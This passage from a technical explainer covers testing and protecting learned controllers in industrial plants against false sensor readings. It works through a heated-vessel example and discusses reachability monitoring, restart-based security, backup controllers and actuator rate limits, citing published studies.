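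In these tests too, the return was a poor indicator of safety violations. In a simulated driving task with a speed limit of 10 km/h, false readings lowered the return from 256.5 to between 246.7 and 255.8, but raised the average number of steps above the speed limit from 0.01 to as many as 11.93 per run. In a drone task, larger errors increased the return from 829 to 964, while the safety cost rose from about 9 to 256 in runs of at most 300 steps. Going too fast was one of the violations in that task, which may explain why both rose together.

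Counting total violations per run can also mislead by making the most dangerous condition look like an improvement. In another drone task, Fan and colleagues found that larger errors eventually reduced this total because runs ended sooner, even though the share of steps with a violation rose from 9% to 26% and the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The same kind of mistake could occur in evaluating a process plant if minutes above a temperature limit were counted but the shutdown that stopped the count was ignored.

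A test on a small wheeled robot avoided this problem. The robot drove segments of 300 steps under a learned policy, and if it left the track, the remaining steps counted as violations. With false inputs designed to cause violations, it left the track in 17 of 19 segments, and half of the segments lasted no more than 93 steps. With random errors under the same per-step bound, it stayed on the track in all five segments, and its violation rate was 8%, close to the 9% without errors. The samples are small, but they show on real hardware that a per-step bound alone does not determine the harm.

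The measures in this study omit some of what a plant operator would want to know. In most of the simulated tasks, a vehicle just outside its boundary adds as much to the safety cost as one far outside it, so the cost reflects time beyond the limit but not peak deviation. The experiments also do not measure recovery time, which would require restoring correct readings partway through a run and recording how long the vehicle took to return to normal operation.

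## How can a learned controller be tested and protected with plant dynamics in mind?

A test of a learned controller has to include false readings of different durations that begin at different points in the plant's operation. The test below uses the heated vessel, and its figures are again calculations. The protective designs later in the section come mostly from studies of conventional controllers.

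### A simulation test

For the vessel, a test could combine these values:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Size of the error | 0.5, 1, 3 and 10 °C |
| Pattern | always low, always high, alternating, frozen |
| Duration | one reading, one minute, ten minutes, one hour |
| Plant condition | steady, feed 6 °C warmer, setpoint raised from 50 to 60 °C |
| Onset | 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 minutes after the feed or setpoint change |

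The durations should cover the time constants of both the loop and the plant. One reading lasts about a tenth of the vessel's closed-loop time constant, and an hour is six times the water's own time constant. Tests on a balancing pole would need durations from milliseconds to a few seconds.

The table gives about 570 combinations, since a frozen reading has no size to vary and a steady plant needs only one onset time. Repeating each combination 20 times under different random disturbances takes about 11,000 runs. If each run covers two hours, the simulation has to compute about eight million steps, which is a modest amount of computation for a model this simple.

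To measure the state deviation, every run needs a twin with correct readings and otherwise identical conditions. The program should record four results:

- the peak deviation;
- the smallest safety margin during the run;
- the time to limit, or a note that the plant never reached one;
- the recovery time, from the last false reading until the deviation stays below a chosen value, such as 0.1 °C.

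A run that ends in a shutdown has no recovery time. Entering zero would make the worst runs look like the fastest recoveries.

The average time to limit can also mislead. If a new safeguard prevents all the slow crossings but none of the fast ones, the average time among the remaining crossings falls even though the plant is safer. The share of runs that cross within one minute, ten minutes and an hour shows the improvement.

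### Averages and rare crossings

Suppose the water peaks at 60.5 °C in 990 runs and at 64 °C in the other ten. The average peak is 60.54 °C, almost 2.5 degrees below the limit, yet one run in a hundred crosses it. The test report should therefore give the number of crossings and the smallest margin for each combination of conditions. Pooling steady runs and runs with setpoint changes could hide a problem that occurs only during the changes.

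A small set of test runs can miss rare limit crossings. If one run in a hundred crosses the limit, 100 independent runs have a 37% chance of containing no crossing. If one run in 10,000 does, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crossing.

In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared random tests with a directed search, which uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one. They tested 20 combinations of a simulated machine and a learned policy. For an F16 aircraft, about four of 40,000 random displacements (0.01%) led to a safety violation, compared with 2.60% of the simulated flights in the directed search. For a helicopter, the rates were 0.00% in the random tests and 0.26% in the search.

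The search concentrated on dangerous states, so the higher percentages do not estimate how often these machines would fail in service. They do show that a random test can find almost no failures even when failures exist nearby. The study displaced the machine's true state and left the readings correct, so a test of false readings would need a separate search.

### A conventional controller on the same plant

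If the water level crosses its limit in a test, either the policy or the plant dynamics could be responsible. Repeating the runs with a conventional controller on the same simulated vessel helps tell which.

The steep policy from an earlier section jumps to full power below 59.9 °C. One reading that is 0.2 °C too low warms the water twenty times as much under this policy as under the proportional controller with g = 5. The heater and the water are identical, so the difference comes from the policy. If the thermometer sticks at 50 °C, both controllers go to full power and the water crosses the limit at the same moment. Retraining the policy to respond more gently near the setpoint would not help in that case.

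The comparison is fair only if both controllers handle real disturbances about equally well. A sluggish conventional controller would respond weakly to false readings because it responds weakly to everything. A third set of runs with the heater power fixed shows how the vessel behaves by itself, and changing the amount of water shows how much protection its inertia provides.

### The time available in the heated vessel

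When false readings keep the heater at full power, the water approaches its full-power resting temperature T_rest exponentially. From a starting temperature T₀, it reaches the limit T_lim after

t = τ ln[(T_rest − T₀) / (T_rest − T_lim)].

The vessel has a time constant τ of 600 s and would settle at 80 °C. Starting from the 60 °C setpoint, it reaches the 63 °C limit after 600 ln(20/17), or about 98 s. With a larger heater of 280 kW, it would settle at 90 °C and reach the limit in 600 ln(30/27), or about 63 s. This is much shorter than the ten-minute time constant because the water reaches the limit after only a tenth of its 30 °C rise.

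Only part of that time is available for a response. Suppose heat stored in the metal of the heater warms the water by another 0.3 °C after the power goes off. The power then has to go off before the water reaches 62.7 °C, which shortens the available time from 98 s to 87 s. A detector that needs three suspicious readings takes up to 30 s, and switching to another controller might take 10 s. That leaves 47 s to spare with the 240 kW heater and about 17 s with the larger one.

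The starting temperature matters just as much. The setpoint change described earlier peaks at 61.6 °C. From there, the original vessel would reach its limit in 48 s at full power, or sooner once stored heat is included.

### Monitoring the states a plant could reach

A monitor can repeat this calculation continuously, without waiting for evidence that a reading is false. In this method, called reachability analysis, a program computes all the states the plant could reach from its current state within a given time and checks whether any of them lies beyond a limit. If a response takes 40 s and stored heat adds 0.3 °C, the vessel's monitor has to raise the alarm before the water passes 61.5 °C.

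This works only if the monitor knows the true temperature, but the thermometer may be wrong. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2023) calculates how far the true state could be from the estimate without anyone noticing.

Their plant has a Kalman filter, a program that combines a model's predictions with the readings to estimate the state. An anomaly detector raises an alarm when a reading differs from its prediction by more than noise would normally explain. Errors small enough to pass as noise can still mislead the estimate gradually. For a plant with one variable, ignoring random noise, the hidden error h follows

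h(k+1) = a h(k) − L r(k),

where r is the difference between reading and prediction, and L is the weight the filter gives it. If r never exceeds r_max in size, h cannot exceed L r_max / (1 − a).

For the vessel, a is 0.9835. With L = 0.1 and differences of up to 0.5 °C going unnoticed, the true temperature could end up 3 °C above the estimate, which is the whole margin. In an accumulating plant a is 1, so the formula sets no upper limit and hidden errors can grow without bound. In a runaway plant they grow faster. A plant's tendency to settle therefore limits the errors a monitor can miss, as well as helping the controller.

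With several variables, the possible states form an ellipsoid around the estimate x̂:

(x − x̂)ᵀ Π⁻¹ (x − x̂) ≤ 1.

The matrix Π, which the program computes in advance, describes the ellipsoid's size and shape. During operation, the monitor predicts the estimate for the coming minutes, places the ellipsoid around each predicted point, and checks whether the ellipsoid touches a safety limit. This is fast enough for a process plant, since predicting about 30 minutes ahead took less than the 1.8 s between readings.

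Azzam and colleagues tested the monitor on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant under conventional control. For each look-ahead time, they ran 500 simulations in which randomly chosen sensor readings drifted slowly from their true values. A look-ahead of about 15 minutes gave 90.8% true positives and 4.05% false positives. The monitor missed more dangerous cases with shorter times, and it produced many more false positives with much longer ones because its predictions became less accurate.

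A false positive here was a run in which the monitor warned of damage but the anomaly detector caught the false readings first. Every run contained false readings, so 4.05% is not the rate of unnecessary warnings in normal operation.

An earlier study, *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2022), gives some idea of that rate. It presents a two-level warning system based on the same principle and tests it in two scenarios. In the first, the reactor was running steadily when its level reading drifted, and a high-level warning came 19 hours before the damage. In the second, operators were gradually lowering the reactor pressure when the pressure reading began to drift, and the high-level warning came 13 hours before the damage. A simple monitor that trusted the estimated state would have shown the pressure moving away from danger.

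However, a low-level warning was active for most of the first run, even before the readings became false. Azzam and colleagues suggest that operators respond to it by collecting data rather than intervening in the process. The high-level warning showed only that a well-hidden error could bring the plant to a limit within two readings, or 3.6 s. The damage came many hours later because the actual error grew slowly, whereas the monitor had to allow for the largest error that could remain hidden.

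Both studies rely on linear models of the plant. The 2023 study's model has 50 state variables and was fitted to a nonlinear simulation, so its predictions may be wrong far from the conditions used to fit it.

The formula for the hidden error would carry over unchanged to a learned controller. It does not contain the control law, because the filter receives the commands the controller issued. The prediction of future states does depend on the controller, so the monitor would have to run the trained network forward at each step. Neither study tested this.

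### Restarting the controller while the plant coasts

Inertia can also give a controller time to restart. Restarting from a protected copy removes any changes someone has made to the control software, and the plant hardly moves during the restart. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) worked out when this is safe.

After each restart, the computer's outside connections stay closed while a simple backup controller runs the plant and a program calculates when to restart next. The next restart must finish before any sequence of commands could take the plant past a limit. The backup controller must then be able to keep the plant within its limits and, within a set time, bring it to a region where the backup can hold it indefinitely. If no restart time meets these conditions, the backup stays in charge until the margin has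 grown. A separate timer triggers the restart, so altered software cannot prevent it.

The longest safe time between restarts was calculated as 6,235 s (about 1 hour and 44 minutes) for a simulated warehouse, whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 °C, but only 1.23 s for a small laboratory helicopter. Abdi and colleagues estimated that the main controller would be available 99.9% of the time in the warehouse and 64.3% of the time in the helicopter.

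The heated vessel falls in between. At full power, it heats from 60 °C to the limit in 98 s, so the next restart must finish by then. If the computer takes 10 s to restart and spends another 10 s with its connections closed, the main controller can work for about 87 s in every 107, or 81% of the time.

*FIRED* (2017) tried frequent resets on a real car engine and a quadcopter, and reports that the engine tolerated a 20 ms reset every 125 ms. The quadcopter often crashed during ordinary 1.5 s reboots. Restoring a saved copy of the memory took only 3 ms and let it fly stably with a reset about every second, but more frequent resets made it oscillate. For a car's brakes, the paper calculates that resets would weaken deceleration by 9 to 13.8%.

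The actuator's behavior during a restart matters as much as the length of the restart. In the design by Abdi and colleagues, the actuators keep carrying out the last command, so the vessel continues to heat up if that command is full power. If the heater switches off during the restart instead, the water cools by nearly 4 °C in the first minute, which is safe in this vessel. In a reactor that depends on a cooling pump, switching the pump off could be more dangerous than letting it continue with the last command.

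*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) describes a case where coasting is safe. One vehicle follows another under a controller that issues harmful commands whenever it is running. During each restart, resistance slows the following vehicle, which restores the gap. The drawback is that the controller has to be off half the time.

Restarting the controller does little against a faulty thermometer. Abdi and colleagues assume that the sensors are accurate, although altered software may change their readings afterwards. If the instrument is wrong, the restarted controller receives the same false reading and uses it to calculate the next restart. A restart does erase false readings stored in the controller's memory, but it also erases useful information. The vessel's integrating controller, for example, would lose the running total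 it needs to supply 160 kW.

Regular restarts can help an intruder. Abdi and colleagues give an example in which an attack is most likely to succeed soon after the computer starts, so each restart gives the intruder another good opportunity. Over part of the period they examined, the total risk was higher with restarts than without them.

### Switching to a backup controller

A backup controller can take over without a restart. This works if the plant is still in a state from which the backup can recover, and if the backup does not depend on the same false reading. The level alarms at Buncefield did not meet the second condition, because they relied on the false level reading.

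A backup controller for this vessel could work without a thermometer by heating at a constant 140 kW, which would let the water settle at 55 °C. If the feed became 6 °C warmer, the water would settle at 61 °C, still below the limit. However, the product would normally be 5 °C too cool, and nothing would correct for disturbances. This backup works only because the vessel's temperature settles on its own, so an accumulating or runaway plant would need a backup with a trustworthy sensor.

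The switch could use a second, independent thermometer. If it acts at 62 °C, the full-power example leaves 34 s for switching and for the remaining heat to reach the water. A lower threshold would leave more time but interrupt more setpoint changes. For example, the overshoot to 61.6 °C would trigger a switch set at 61.5 °C even if every reading were correct.

Xiong and colleagues trained a backup, which they call a shield, for learned controllers. They used safe and unsafe runs from their directed search to train one network to recognise states that lead to a violation and another to bring the machine back to safety. The original policy remains in control until the first network detects such a state. The shield doesn't require knowledge of the policy's internal workings, which is useful when a plant owner has bought a finished controller.

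The shield prevented between 82.6% and 100% of the violations that the search had found against the original policies, and it changed return by only about 6% on average. When Xiong and colleagues ran a new search against the shielded policies, it found between 23% and 100% fewer unsafe states than before, depending on the machine. The reduction was only 23% for a simulated humanoid robot, even though the shield had prevented 91.9% of that robot's original violations. A protected controller therefore needs a fresh test, because its designers have already dealt with the old dangerous cases.

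Xiong and colleagues do not claim a guarantee. No policy can recover from some states, and the detector may fail in situations unlike its training examples. Their perturbations also changed the machine's actual state, not its sensor readings, so the shield always received the true state. A false reading could make the detector and the backup policy wrong at the same time.

The 2026 studies by Fan and colleagues and by Haroon and colleagues also tested learned controllers. Unlike the test at the start of this section, neither study varied duration and onset together across setpoint changes.

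### Limiting how fast commands may change

A rate limit on the actuator gives a plant with little inertia some of the protection of a slower one. Unlike training for contraction, it can be added to any policy without changing the policy itself. If the vessel's heater power can change by only 10 kW per minute, a single false reading of 50 °C warms the water by less than 0.01 °C instead of 0.33 °C.

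The benefit is smaller when the false reading lasts, and the limit slows the response to real disturbances as well. The table compares a thermometer stuck at 50 °C with a true disturbance, feed water that suddenly arrives 12 °C warmer, under the proportional policy with g = 5:

| Fastest change in heater power | Time to limit with the stuck thermometer | Peak temperature with warmer feed and correct readings |
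|---|---|---|
| no limit | 1.6 min | 62.0 °C |
| 20 kW per minute | 3.7 min | 62.0 °C |
| 10 kW per minute | 5.3 min | 62.2 °C |
| 5 kW per minute | 7.8 min | 63.6 °C |

A limit of 10 kW per minute more than triples the time available, and the water gets only 0.2 °C hotter during the real disturbance. At 5 kW per minute, the water crosses the safety limit even with an accurate thermometer, because the heater can't reduce its power fast enough. The right rate limit depends on the fastest real disturbance the plant has to withstand. An emergency cut-off must bypass the rate limit, or the limit would slow it too.

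In a runaway plant, a rate limit on the command can make recovery impossible. If the command starts at its resting value and can change no faster than a rate r, the controller can recover only from displacements smaller than r times the plant's time constant. The invented runaway plant has a time constant of 600 s, so with a limit of 0.2 °C per minute, any displacement above 2 °C keeps growing, even if the actuator is strong enough to hold it. A rate limit also delays every correction, so a policy that was stable without one may start to oscillate, and engineers would have to repeat the whole test with the limit in place.
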